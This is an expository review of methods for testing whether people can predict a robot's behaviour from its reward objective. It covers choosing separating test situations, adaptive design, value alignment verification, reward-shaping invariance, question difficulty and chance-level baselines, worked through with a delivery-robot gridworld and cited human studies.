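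Ties are a problem because someone who believes in a rival objective that permits two answers could give either. But some ties are harmless. For example, if the robot can pass above or below the mud in the same number of steps, and no rival objective distinguishes between these routes, the researcher can count both as "around".

For the delivery robot and four equally likely penalties, the procedure picks d = 2 first. Either d = 4 or d = 8 then adds half a bit by separating 3 from 10. The map with two mud tiles and a two-step detour adds the last half bit by separating 0 from 1.5. These three questions identify any of the four penalties, but a researcher who chooses the second question after seeing the first answer needs only two. Participants who predict "around" at d = 2 get the map with d = 4, and the others get the map with two mud tiles.

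Amin and Singh proved that picking one situation at a time comes close to optimal in a similar problem, although it does not guarantee the best set. At each step, their algorithm picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of reward functions, even when the agent's behavior is least informative. It needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much. They also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with a range of settings for the learning algorithm. Even the best combination of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in the estimated reward of at least one square.

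In 2026, Larian and colleagues tested a related method that first picks environments that together produce as many different inequalities as possible, then picks feedback within them. They compared it with a baseline that spread the same number of queries randomly over the environments. In each of two simulated domains, they generated 50 environments and held out 10 for testing. On the held-out environments, the rewards learned with their method had zero regret in one domain and almost none in the other, while the rewards learned with random selection had substantially more. One reason was that, in a world with lava, randomly picked pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so comparing them provided little information about its penalty. The learner was an algorithm that drew every valid conclusion from its data, so a person taught or tested on the same environments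 might gain less.

There is some evidence that picking situations by intuition works less well than picking them by computer. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* (2020) describes a study by Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts in economics and the behavioral sciences to set two features of an economic game so that competing models of how people play would differ as much as possible. The experts' design was more expensive and less informative than one chosen by computer.

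### Adapting the test to each answer

In adaptive design optimization, psychologists choose each question based on the answers to earlier ones. They developed the method partly to tell apart models whose predictions are nearly the same. In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2009) were the first to use it with people rather than in simulations. They compared three equations for how quickly people forget. Participants studied six words, spent between 1 and 40 seconds reading other words aloud, and then tried to recall the originals. An algorithm picked the three delays expected to reveal most about which equation was right, then updated its choice after each participant.

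The experiment had four runs with five participants each. Two runs clearly favored the same equation, giving it probabilities of 0.89 and more than 0.99. The other two were inconclusive, and in both that equation was the least likely. The algorithm tended to pick delays at which the equations differed most, but this did not make up for noisy answers and differences between people.

Adaptive tests also depend heavily on the probabilities the researcher starts with. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated experiments in which those probabilities did not match the people being tested. When the goal was to estimate a number within a known model, adaptive selection still did better than other methods. When the goal was to decide between models, wrong starting probabilities could favor the wrong model, and adaptive selection made this worse. A prediction test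 can have either goal. If the researcher is sure that a person is planning with some mud penalty in mind, finding its size is estimation. Finding out whether the person is planning at all, or only copying what they saw, is a choice between models, so adaptive selection is riskier.

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (2024) likewise warns that a wrong model may do the most damage in adaptive experiments, and adds that participants may notice the test changing and behave differently. Most prediction tests compare groups who saw different explanations, and a fixed test also makes their scores easier to compare. For those studies, a fixed set of separating situations is probably better, even if it requires a few more questions.

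### A driver's test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use similar mathematics with the roles reversed. The robot answers questions that show whether its objective is compatible with a person's. They compare this to a driver's test and want it to be as short as possible. Under the strictest standard, a robot passes if every policy that is optimal under its objective is also optimal under the person's.

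An objective can belong to the behavior equivalence class of the person's best policy and still allow wrong behavior. An objective that gives every behavior a reward of zero belongs to every such class, because it makes all behavior optimal. Similarly, a mud penalty of exactly 2 makes the robot's two-step detour optimal, but it makes walking through the mud equally good. Brown and colleagues exclude these cases by replacing "at least as much reward" in the inequalities with "more reward". They then remove every inequality that follows from the others and turn the rest into questions.

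The resulting tests can be very short. In one grid world, the person's objective gave 50 points for reaching a goal, −1 for each ordinary tile and −50 for each water tile. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that acts to maximize some weighted sum of the same features. Each question asked which of two trajectories the robot preferred. One checked that it preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it preferred crossing land to crossing water. In a driving simulation with simulated human preferences, one test with perfect accuracy used 6 of 100 available questions. In a small pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

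Brown and colleagues also tried asking what the robot would do in critical states, where its choice of action makes a large difference to the reward. This took many more questions, because the same few considerations made many of the states critical. In a prediction test, then, a high-stakes situation doesn't necessarily separate one objective from another. A robot at the edge of deep water has a lot to lose, for example, but it will back away under almost any objective a participant might imagine.

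Checking whether an agent has one particular objective can take fewer questions than finding out which objective it has. Amin and Singh's method for finding the objective needs more environments as the number of states or the required precision grows. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially built environments are enough to check an objective approximately across all environments with the same states and rewards. A prediction test is usually this kind of check, because the researcher already knows the robot's objective. But the two-environment result would be hard to use with people, because it requires knowing what the agent would do in every state of both environments.

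It also requires the agent to behave optimally under some objective. Brown and colleagues show that without this assumption, no finite number of observed actions can prove that an agent is aligned, because an agent acting at random might happen to choose well every time. People who guess or copy may also fail to satisfy the assumption. However, Brown and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day use such tests to assess a person.

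### Objectives that no forecast can separate

Some objectives lead to the same behavior in every situation, so no choice of situations will reveal which one a participant has in mind. The simplest case is multiplying every weight by the same positive number. A robot with penalties of 2 per step and 6 per mud tile behaves exactly like one with penalties of 1 and 3. Researchers can therefore fix the scale in advance without losing anything, as Lee and colleagues do by setting the length of the weight vector w to 1.

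Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a less obvious case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The delivery robot does not discount, so γ is 1. This change, known as potential-based shaping, never affects which policies are optimal.

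Let Φ be minus the distance to the delivery robot's destination. The robot then gains 1 point for every step closer and loses 1 for every step farther away. On the second map, the destination is four steps away, so these points add up to 4 on any route that reaches it. The straight route's reward rises from −7 to −3 and the detour's from −8 to −4, so the straight route is still better by 1. A participant who believes the robot is rewarded for getting closer to its destination will therefore make the same predictions as one who believes it is penalized only for steps and mud.

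The deduction for moving away is essential. A robot that gained 3 points for each step closer, and lost nothing extra for stepping back, would earn 1 point every time it took one step back and one forward. It would earn more by pacing back and forth forever than by delivering the package, and anyone could see the difference. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping of this kind and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior.

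Whether two reward functions are equivalent also depends on the type of task. Amin and Singh's agent acts forever, so adding the same constant to the reward of every state doesn't change its behavior. The delivery robot stops when it arrives, so adding a constant can change what it does. Adding 1 to the reward for each step would cancel its step penalty, and it would then take a detour of any length to avoid mud.

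None of these ambiguities interferes with predicting behavior. Amin, Jiang and Singh argue in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that researchers need only identify the group of objectives that produce the same behavior in every task, because this allows perfect predictions in new tasks. The ambiguity matters if researchers want to know how a participant would explain the robot's behavior, in which case they have to ask the participant.

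A robot that makes mistakes can reveal slightly more about its objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that choose an action less often the more reward it loses. If an observer knows how strongly a given loss of reward discourages such an agent, the frequency of its mistakes reveals the scale of its rewards. Even then, the observer cannot detect potential-based shaping.

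A test separates far fewer objectives when all its situations resemble each other. Suppose the delivery robot moves exactly where it steers on firm ground but can slip sideways on ice. One possible objective penalizes all contact with mud, and another penalizes mud only when the robot steered into it. The two agree on every map with firm ground but may differ on ice, so a test on firm ground cannot show whether people would predict the robot well on ice. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the reward can depend on where a move ends up, an objective that fits one environment perfectly may be almost arbitrary in another where the same actions have different effects.

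The procedure also cannot test for a rival that is not on the list. With only the four penalties from the table, the maps with d = 4 and d = 8 are equally good second choices after d = 2. But a participant who thinks the penalty is 6 would answer correctly at d = 2 and d = 8 and be wrong only at d = 4. When maps tie, it is safer to choose the one that puts the tighter limit on the penalty.

A missing feature is harder to guard against than a missing number. Suppose every detour in the test passes to the left of the mud. A participant might think that the robot doesn't care about mud but gains 3 points for passing on the left. This person predicts the left-hand detour at d = 2 and the straight route at d = 4, as does someone who knows that the mud penalty is 3. Flipping the d = 2 map so that the detour passes on the right separates the two beliefs.

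## How hard is a given situation to predict?

A situation that separates rival objectives can still be so easy that almost everybody predicts it correctly, or so hard that almost nobody does. Estimating difficulty in advance lets researchers build tests that cover a range of difficulties. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed estimating it from the right answer alone. They take the behavior equivalence class of the robot's best trajectory, which is the set of weights that make it optimal, and measure its area on the sphere of possible weights. The smaller the area, the more precisely a participant must know the weights to predict correctly. If the area is large, a rough idea of the objective will probably be enough.

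This measure gives each question one difficulty, whoever is answering. But a question can be hard for a beginner and easy for someone who has watched the robot for an hour. In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues therefore brought in the participant's beliefs:

difficulty = 1 / size of (B ∩ E)

Here B is the set of weights the participant might still believe in, E is the set of weights that would produce the right answer, and their overlap, B ∩ E, is the set of the participant's possible beliefs that lead to the right answer.

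Suppose a participant knows that the delivery robot's steps carry a penalty and has watched it take a two-step detour around one mud tile. Together, these facts narrow the possible weights to a range of about 27 degrees. The participant now faces one of two questions.

| Question | Right answer | Weights that produce it (E) | Overlap with the participant's 27 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new map with a two-step detour | Around | 27 degrees | 27 degrees |
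| A map with a four-step detour | Through | 166 degrees | 13 degrees |

The four-step question is much easier than the two-step one by the 2021 measure, because any mud penalty up to 4 produces the right answer. But it is harder for this participant, because fewer than half of the weights they might believe in lead to the right answer, "through". All of those weights lead to the right answer on the new two-step map.

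The formula needs a small correction before anyone uses it to compare people. If someone has narrowed the mud penalty to between 2.9 and 3.1, their B is very small, so the overlap is small too, and the formula would rate even trivial questions as hard for this near-expert. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes the measure as the proportion of a person's beliefs that would yield the correct answer, which avoids the problem.

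### How well the measure predicted scores

Lee and colleagues tested the overlap measure online with 216 people, then removed four whose scores were unusually low. Each participant worked through three grid domains. In the first, the delivery robot could here also recharge its battery. In the second, the robot crossed two kinds of tile with different penalties. In the third, it lost less energy per move if it rode a skateboard or followed a marked path. The researchers used abstract shapes and colors in place of the mud, batteries and skateboards so that participants could not guess the weights from everyday knowledge.

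The researchers told participants which features mattered in each domain but not how much each one mattered. Participants watched five demonstrations, or seven in the skateboard domain, and could replay them. They then predicted the robot's path in six held-out situations and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Any optimal path counted as correct.

Lee and colleagues ranked all possible situations in each domain by overlap and sorted them into five groups. They took two easy questions from the group with the most overlap, two medium ones from the middle group, and two hard ones from the group with the least. The table compares the results with those of the 2021 study, which also used three grid domains with six questions each.

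| Study | Participants | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rank correlation of difficulty and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (area) | 162 | 89% | 68% | 36% | −0.40 |
| 2022 (overlap) | 212 | 86% | 71% | 40% | −0.36 |

Both measures clearly sort questions into levels that people find easier and harder. Confidence also fell as difficulty rose, but the correlation is only strong enough to make confidence a rough guide to difficulty. The researchers left out the second and fourth groups, which made the levels easier to tell apart, so the 2022 result does not show that overlap can rank two questions of similar difficulty.

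It also doesn't show that overlap predicts scores better than area does. The scores in the two studies are similar, and the studies differed in their questions, their demonstrations and one of their domains. A direct comparison would rate the same questions by both measures and check which rating better matched people's mistakes. Until someone does this, the main reason to prefer overlap is the kind of argument that the four-step map illustrates.

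The levels are also relative to each domain, so an easy skateboard question may be harder than a medium delivery question. In a later experiment, Lee found skateboard questions harder overall than delivery questions, although both domains had three features. Deciding whether to fetch the skateboard means adding the distance to it and the distance from there to the goal, while a mud tile usually requires only looking at the tiles around it.

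### Demonstrations chosen to surprise

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of teaching in the 2022 study. Half the participants saw demonstrations chosen to contradict what a learner would expect. The algorithm that chose them samples weights the learner might attribute to the robot and works out the path the learner would expect under each. It then picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of those beliefs, updates its estimate of what the learner believes, and repeats. For example, after seeing the delivery robot take a two-step detour, many learners might expect it to take a four-step detour too, so watching it walk straight through the mud would teach them a lot.

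The other half saw standard demonstrations, which the researchers chose by the 2021 method, without considering the learner's expectations. In each domain, every set of demonstrations left the same area of possible weights at the end. A perfect IRL learner would therefore have done equally well with any of them.

The surprising demonstrations lowered scores on easy questions from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002) and raised scores on hard questions from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048). The overall effect was not significant (p = 0.49). The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, which only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

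Not everyone who saw surprising demonstrations did worse on the easy questions. In each half of the study, some participants saw demonstrations that introduced the features gradually, for example mud first, then recharging, then trade-offs between the two.

| Demonstrations | Gradual introduction of features | Easy | Hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
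| Standard | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Surprising | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Surprising | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The whole loss on easy questions came from the group that saw surprising demonstrations without a gradual introduction. The group that had both the surprising demonstrations and the gradual introduction did as well on easy questions as any other and had the highest average on hard ones, though the four groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. This group also reported the most mental effort, with a median rating of 3 out of 5 against 2 in the other groups, so effort does not explain the mistakes on easy questions.

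Two years later, Lee and colleagues suggested that the lessons may have moved too quickly past the early concepts, which the easy questions tested. The group averages fit this explanation. Without a gradual introduction, the algorithm would have needed fewer surprising demonstrations to convey the same information. To keep the number of demonstrations equal across groups in two of the domains, the researchers had the algorithm include one with only 70% of the largest possible gain.

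Lee repeats the 2022 figures and adds a breakdown by domain. The differences were significant only in the skateboard domain, where surprising demonstrations lowered scores on easy questions from 77% to 59% and raised them on hard questions from 27% to 49%. Lee ran this analysis after seeing strong differences between domains in a later experiment, so the result needs to be confirmed with new participants.

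The reversal is odd if people learn by narrowing down the weights, because anyone who knows the weights precisely enough to answer the hard questions should also be able to answer the easy ones. Lee suspects that some participants were instead copying the later demonstrations from memory, and those demonstrations resembled the hard questions more closely.

### The mix of questions can decide which method wins

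The 2022 test had equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the surprising demonstrations lowered scores by seven percentage points on one type and raised them by seven on the other. A different mix could have made either method look better, even with the same participants. The table uses the study's scores to show what the averages would be on tests made up only of easy and hard questions.

| Share of easy questions | All domains: standard | All domains: surprising | Skateboard: standard | Skateboard: surprising |
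|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| 50% | 64% | 64% | 52% | 54% |
| 25% | 50% | 54% | 40% | 52% |

A researcher who wrote mostly easy questions would recommend the standard demonstrations, and one who wrote mostly hard questions would recommend the surprising ones, even though both scored and analyzed the answers correctly. With an even mix, a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the choice of demonstrations made no difference.

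The 2021 study found a similar pattern. Some participants saw only highly informative demonstrations, while others saw a sequence that built up from less informative ones. The first group scored higher on hard questions (46% vs. 34%) and slightly lower on easy and medium ones, though the differences on easy and medium questions were not significant. Across all questions, the order and choice of demonstrations had no detectable effect (p = 0.98). In another comparison, removing visual clutter from the demonstrations and keeping consecutive maps similar, so that the important change stood out, raised scores on hard questions from 31% to 45% but had no significant effect on easy or medium questions, or overall.

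Studies that compare explanations should therefore report scores at each level of difficulty. If a single score is necessary, it should weight each level by how often people will meet such situations and how much a wrong prediction would matter. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car mostly needs to predict routine behavior, while an engineer certifying the car has more reason to care about rare situations in which its priorities conflict.

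### Scores near the top and bottom of the scale

It is hard to tell which teaching method is better from questions that nearly everyone answers correctly (a ceiling effect). On the 2022 study's easy questions, participants who saw standard demonstrations already scored 90%, so another method could have raised the score by at most 10 percentage points but lowered it by far more. A test full of easy questions is therefore better at detecting harm than improvement.

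A ceiling effect may partly explain why clearer visuals did not help with easy questions in 2021, when the average was 89%. It is a poor explanation for the medium questions, where participants averaged 68% and had plenty of room to improve.

Ceilings also make equal differences in percentage points misleading. The surprising demonstrations raised the share of wrong answers on easy questions from 10% to 17%, an increase of more than two-thirds. On hard questions, they reduced it from 63% to 56%, a decrease of about one-ninth. The gain and loss cancel out if the researcher counts percentage points, but not if the researcher compares proportional changes in the error rate.

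A question can also be so hard that people learn something useful and still get it wrong. In the 2021 study, no group averaged more than 50% on hard questions, and Lee and colleagues concluded that participants had largely failed to understand the subtler parts of the robot's behavior. Answering correctly often required calculating the rewards exactly. Someone whose estimate of the mud penalty improves from 10 to 5 has learned a lot, but will still wrongly predict that the delivery robot takes a four-step detour.

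Scoring answers only as optimal or not makes this floor effect worse. In a later comparison of teaching methods, Lee found no significant differences using this score but did find one using regret. Lee chose regret after seeing the results, which weakens that evidence somewhat.

Reviewing this line of work in 2025, Narayan described an apparent limit on how well people understand nuanced policies, even after several kinds of teaching. Narayan suggested that one reason may be that the studies showed people only correct behavior, with no mistakes to learn from.

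### The researchers assumed what participants believed

The overlap measure depends on what each participant believes, which the 2022 study did not measure. When choosing the test questions, Lee and colleagues assumed that everyone who had watched the demonstrations knew only whether each weight was positive or negative. They called this assumption conservative because the demonstrations contained enough information to narrow the weights much further.

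The assumption removes much of the difference between the new measure and the old one. If someone knows only that the delivery robot is penalized for both steps and mud, the possible weights cover 90 degrees. Of these, 27 degrees lead to the right answer on the map with a two-step detour, and 76 degrees lead to it on the map with a four-step detour. The four-step question is therefore easier, as it was under the 2021 measure. The study gave every participant the same B, so it tested a difficulty rating for questions, not one tailored to individuals.

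Some participants may not have known even the signs of the weights. At the end of each domain in the later experiment, Lee asked participants to guess the weights. Only 111 of 202 got all the signs right in the delivery domain, and 107 of 200 in the skateboard domain. These participants had received different lessons from the 2022 participants, and some may have written a penalty as a positive number. But if the figures are even roughly representative, many people did not hold the assumed beliefs.

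A question's difficulty can be badly misjudged if researchers make a wrong assumption about what a person believes. Someone who thinks the delivery robot likes mud will predict "through" on both maps, so they will get the four-step question right and the two-step question wrong, however hard the average participant finds them. To rate questions for individuals, researchers would have to estimate each person's beliefs, for instance from earlier answers, as Lee and colleagues began to do in 2024.

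Better estimates of the weights people have in mind would still miss some sources of difficulty. In the 2021 experiments, the robot could quit when finishing the task would earn less than stopping. These situations had large areas, often half of the sphere, so the measure rated them as easy, but people in pilot tests found them hard to predict. Lee thinks people tried to work out how the robot would complete the task without considering whether it would attempt it. A participant who knew every weight could still make this mistake, and neither area nor overlap would predict it. Lee and colleagues removed the option to quit from their later experiments.

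## What would someone score without knowing the objective?

A score means little until researchers know what people could score without learning anything about the robot's objective. Participants in the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues got 40% of the hard questions right. They had to enter the whole path, and random moves would almost never have produced a correct one. If each question had instead offered two routes, random guessing would have averaged 50%.

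The simplest comparison is the chance level, the expected score of someone who picks answers at random. If participants choose between two routes on the delivery robot's second map, the chance level is 50%. If they draw the route one move at a time, with four directions at each step, the chance of matching the four-move straight route is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

Random guessing is too low a baseline here, because nobody draws a route at random. Many people will draw one straight to the destination, which is correct on this map. Switching from choosing a route to drawing one lowers the chance level from 50% to less than 1%, but these people still score 100% without knowing the objective.

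### Simple rules that score well

A heuristic baseline is the score earned by a fixed, simple rule that ignores the objective. Researchers can calculate it before recruiting anyone by applying the rule to every test map. Suppose a test has ten maps with mud in the way, and the delivery robot takes the detour on eight and goes through the mud on two. The table compares this test with one with five maps of each kind.

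| Way of answering | Eight detours, two go-throughs | Five of each |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always avoid mud | 80% | 50% |
| Always take the shortest path | 20% | 50% |
| Answer "around" on a random 80% of maps | 68% | 50% |

The last row describes someone who has noticed that the robot usually goes around and mixes the two answers accordingly. On the first test, this person's expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In general, the expected score of someone who ignores the maps is

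Σ (share of questions whose right answer is j) × (share of the person's answers that are j)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If every answer is right equally often, the result is the ordinary chance level, whichever answer the person favors.

Balancing the answers does not guard against guessing rules that depend on the map. Suppose the test has four maps where the mud lies off to one side, three where the robot goes around it, and three where the robot goes through it. Someone who always predicts the shortest path gets seven right, and so does someone who always predicts that the robot will avoid mud. A score of 70% could therefore come from either of two opposite beliefs about the robot. Maps without a trade-off can show whether people are paying attention, but researchers should score them separately.

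Another easy baseline for questions about the next action is to always guess the most common one. If a robot drives straight ahead on nine steps out of ten and the researcher picks steps at random, always answering "straight ahead" scores 90%, even with four actions to choose from.

The shortest path should be one of the baselines because people probably expect it by default. Lee and colleagues assumed that participants expect efficiency, and so know before any demonstration that each action carries a penalty. Disguising the mud and batteries as abstract shapes doesn't discourage participants from choosing the shortest path.

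Even in a balanced test, a preference for one answer can also inflate the score on questions where that answer is correct. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, each of the four goals was correct equally often. When participants read descriptions of the agent's next action, they chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times. They correctly identified the agents whose goal was survival 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Someone who picked "survive" just as often without reading the descriptions would have been right about those agents 36% of the time, so about half of the advantage over random guessing came from the answer's popularity. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive than trying to die.

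### A group that sees no demonstrations

Researchers can only test the rules they think of. If a control group answers the same questions without seeing the robot act, its score also reflects people's other habits and expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants, for example, could often pick out the robot arm's real movement before they had seen the arm move.

*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In the study, 26 people taught a simulated robot to reach a preferred goal, or a second goal if the first was too far away. After each round of teaching, one group watched samples of what the robot had learned. The other group saw none until after the final test. Early on and again at the end, both groups predicted the robot's action from five positions and its final destination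 from another five.

| Group | Actions, early | Actions, final | Destinations, early | Destinations, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw no learned behavior | 1.54 of 5 | 3.31 of 5 | 1.90 of 5 | 3.90 of 5 |
| Saw learned behavior | 2.31 of 5 | 4.00 of 5 | 3.30 of 5 | 4.80 of 5 |

Participants chose among three answers for the destination (one goal, the other goal, or neither), so random guessing would average 1.67 of 5. People who saw the learned behavior averaged over three more correct answers than that, and 0.9 more than the control group, which did not see it. The comparison between groups better measures what watching the robot added, because both groups had the same task and the same practice. However, members of the control group had taught the robot themselves, and people without that experience would probably have scored lower.

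A good control group gets the same instructions, list of features and practice maps as the other participants, but no demonstrations. A program that copies the most similar demonstration is a harder baseline to beat, because it uses the robot's behavior.

### How many right answers rule out luck?

Even when random guessing is the right comparison, the average score from guessing is a poor passing mark for one person. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) makes this point about hearing tests in which patients pick what they heard from a short list. Guessers average 1 divided by the number of options, but their individual scores vary around that average, and they vary more on shorter tests. Most published studies with such tests treat the average as the score that guessing produces.

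If someone guesses on n questions and has a probability p of being right on each, the probability of exactly k right answers follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

On a test of six questions with four options each, a guesser has a probability p of 0.25 of getting each question right. The probability is 3.30% for four right answers, 0.44% for five and 0.02% for six, which adds up to about a 4% chance of getting at least four right. The chance of getting at least three right is 17%, so a participant needs four to pass the usual 5% threshold. The table gives the passing mark for tests of other lengths.

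| Options | Questions | Right answers needed | Chance of guessing at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 0.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3.8% |
| 4 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 1.4% |
| 4 | 20 | 9 (45%) | 4.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 (100%) | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1.1% |

With enough questions, the passing mark is close to chance. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (2025), a psychology experiment with 560 two-option trials, participants needed only 54% to pass. Few prediction tests can be that long, because drawing a path takes much longer than pressing one of two keys.

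These passing marks are based on the probability that a guesser gets a given score or better. Steffens and colleagues instead use the probability of getting exactly that score, which is too lenient on long tests. On 100 two-option questions, a guesser has just under a 5% chance of getting exactly 55 right, so 55 would pass, even though a guesser gets 55 or more right 18% of the time.

A score can also be too low to be luck. In a hearing test, this may mean that the patient is faking or the equipment is faulty. In a prediction test, it suggests that the person is consistently applying a wrong belief. A guesser has only a 1.6% chance of getting all six two-route questions wrong, so someone who does may think the delivery robot prefers mud. With four options per question, a guesser gets all six wrong 18% of the time, so the score alone can't reveal such a belief in a test this short.

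Adding questions makes it harder to score well by luck, but a simple rule can still score well. On the test with eight detours and two go-throughs, "always avoid mud" gets eight out of ten, which a guesser would match or beat 5.5% of the time. If the researcher doubles the test and keeps the proportions, the rule gets 16 out of 20, which a guesser would match or beat only 0.6% of the time. The longer test seems to give stronger evidence that someone using the rule knows something about the objective, even though they still get every go-through map wrong. Researchers should therefore report scores separately for the maps on which each simple rule fails.

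### What a group average leaves out

With enough participants, a group's average can be reliably above chance even if most of the group is guessing. Suppose 100 people answer six questions with four options each. If 20 know the objective and answer every question correctly, and the other 80 guess, the group will average about 40%. It would also average 40% if everyone had the same slight advantage over guessing.

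Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, describe this problem in brain research. Researchers train a program to tell from a person's brain activity which of two tasks the person was doing, then check whether its average accuracy across people is above chance (50%). In the standard version, the program's true accuracy for any one person cannot be below chance, because the activity either contains information about the task or doesn't. An average above chance therefore shows that the method works for some people, but not for the typical person.

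Prediction tests differ in that a person with a wrong belief can do worse than chance, which makes averages even harder to interpret. If half of a group knows the delivery robot's objective and the other half believes the reverse, the group will average 50% on a two-route test, the same as a group of guessers.

A better approach is to test each person and then estimate how many truly beat guessing. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, give the formula

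estimated share = (k/n − α) / (1 − α)

where k of n people passed and α is the probability of passing by luck. In the example, the 20 people who know the objective pass, and so do about three of the 80 guessers. With k = 23 and α = 0.038, the estimate is 20%, as it should be.

The method also applies to the results of Towers and colleagues, who gave each participant four questions per type of explanation. Someone guessing at random would get at least three right 5.1% of the time, so the following table counts three or more correct answers as a pass.

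| Explanation | Average score | People with 3 or 4 right (of 100) | Estimated share who beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of similar situations | 53.0% | 44 | 41% |
| Forecasts of future rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 4% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3% |
| Image highlighting influences | 22.5% | 5 | 0% |

With reward forecasts, participants averaged ten percentage points above chance, but hardly any did well. Most of the gain came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. Only this agent had negative rewards, so people could recognize it from a minus sign. Someone who noticed only the minus sign and guessed among the other three goals would have averaged 50%.

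Ince and colleagues stress that such an estimate is the share of people who would pass this particular test. Some people with partial knowledge will fail it, especially when it has only four questions. Towers and colleagues would ask more questions per explanation if they ran the study again.

### A graded score with no obvious zero

Chance levels are easy to calculate when answers are either right or wrong. Many researchers instead give partial credit for a path nearly as good as the robot's, which makes it less clear what someone who doesn't know the objective should score. Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017) used such a score in *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, a study of 90 people recruited online.

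Each participant saw 16 park maps, each with equal numbers of grass and rock tiles and a robot's path from the left side to the right. On six maps, the robot preferred one terrain, which had a cost of 1 per tile, to the other, which had a cost of 10. On the other ten, it had no preference. After each map, participants used sliders to indicate how much the robot liked each terrain. They then drew the path they expected the robot to take on a new map, also half grass and half rock, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

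Li and colleagues scored the drawings with an optimality ratio:

optimality ratio = cost of the best path / cost of the drawn path

The best path scores 1, and a path with twice its cost scores 0.5. Because the score uses costs, it avoids the problem that Sanneman and Shah's ratio has with negative rewards. Every finished path has a finite cost, so no drawing scores 0.

To learn which parts of a demonstration help people learn, the researchers varied the number of forced compromises and what they call inflection points, where the robot changes direction. Inflection points usually come in pairs, because the robot turns aside and then resumes its course. In a compromise, the robot steps onto a worse tile although a better one is within reach, because the better tile would lead to a worse path overall. The researchers forced compromises by running a barrier of the disliked terrain across the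 whole map, so that the robot had to cross it somewhere.

The average scores on the maps with a preference were as follows.

| Changes of direction | No compromises | Four compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Two changes of direction raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.81 when the robot made no compromises. Two more made no difference, except on maps with four compromises, where they raised the average from 0.62 to 0.72. Compromises lowered scores at every level. A perfect IRL learner would see that the robot had no way around the barrier, so it would not conclude that the robot was indifferent to rock. Participants may have drawn that conclusion anyway, and their slider ratings also became less accurate.

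With no changes of direction, participants' confidence rose from 2.81 to 3.17 when the demonstration included compromises, even though their scores fell. Li and colleagues suggest that people who never saw the robot cross a rock felt unsure what it would do if it had to.

When the robot had no terrain preference, average scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. The highest came after demonstrations in which the robot went straight across, and the lowest after those with four changes of direction and a path mostly on one terrain. These scores are not comparable with the lower ones for robots with a preference, because when rock and grass are equally good, the best path is the shortest. The goal was straight ahead, so someone who ignored the demonstration and drew a straight line would score 1. An average of 0.99 may therefore show only that people draw direct paths when nothing suggests otherwise.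 The lower scores are more informative, since an average of 0.83 corresponds to paths about 20% longer than necessary, which suggests that some participants were avoiding one terrain even though the robot had no preference.

### Estimating the score of a straight line

A straight line does much worse when the robot has a preference, but Li and colleagues do not report how much worse, and they had no control group that drew paths without seeing demonstrations. A rough estimate can assume that a straight path on a test map covers about 20 tiles, since four compromises made up 20% of a demonstration's length. If half of those tiles are terrain the robot dislikes, and we leave out the reward for reaching the goal, the straight line has a total penalty of 10 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 110.

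The cost of the best path depends on how the terrain is arranged, so the table tries three possibilities.

| Assumed best path | Its cost | Score of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 24 preferred tiles | 24 | 0.22 |
| 22 preferred tiles, 2 disliked | 42 | 0.38 |
| 16 preferred tiles, 4 disliked | 56 | 0.51 |

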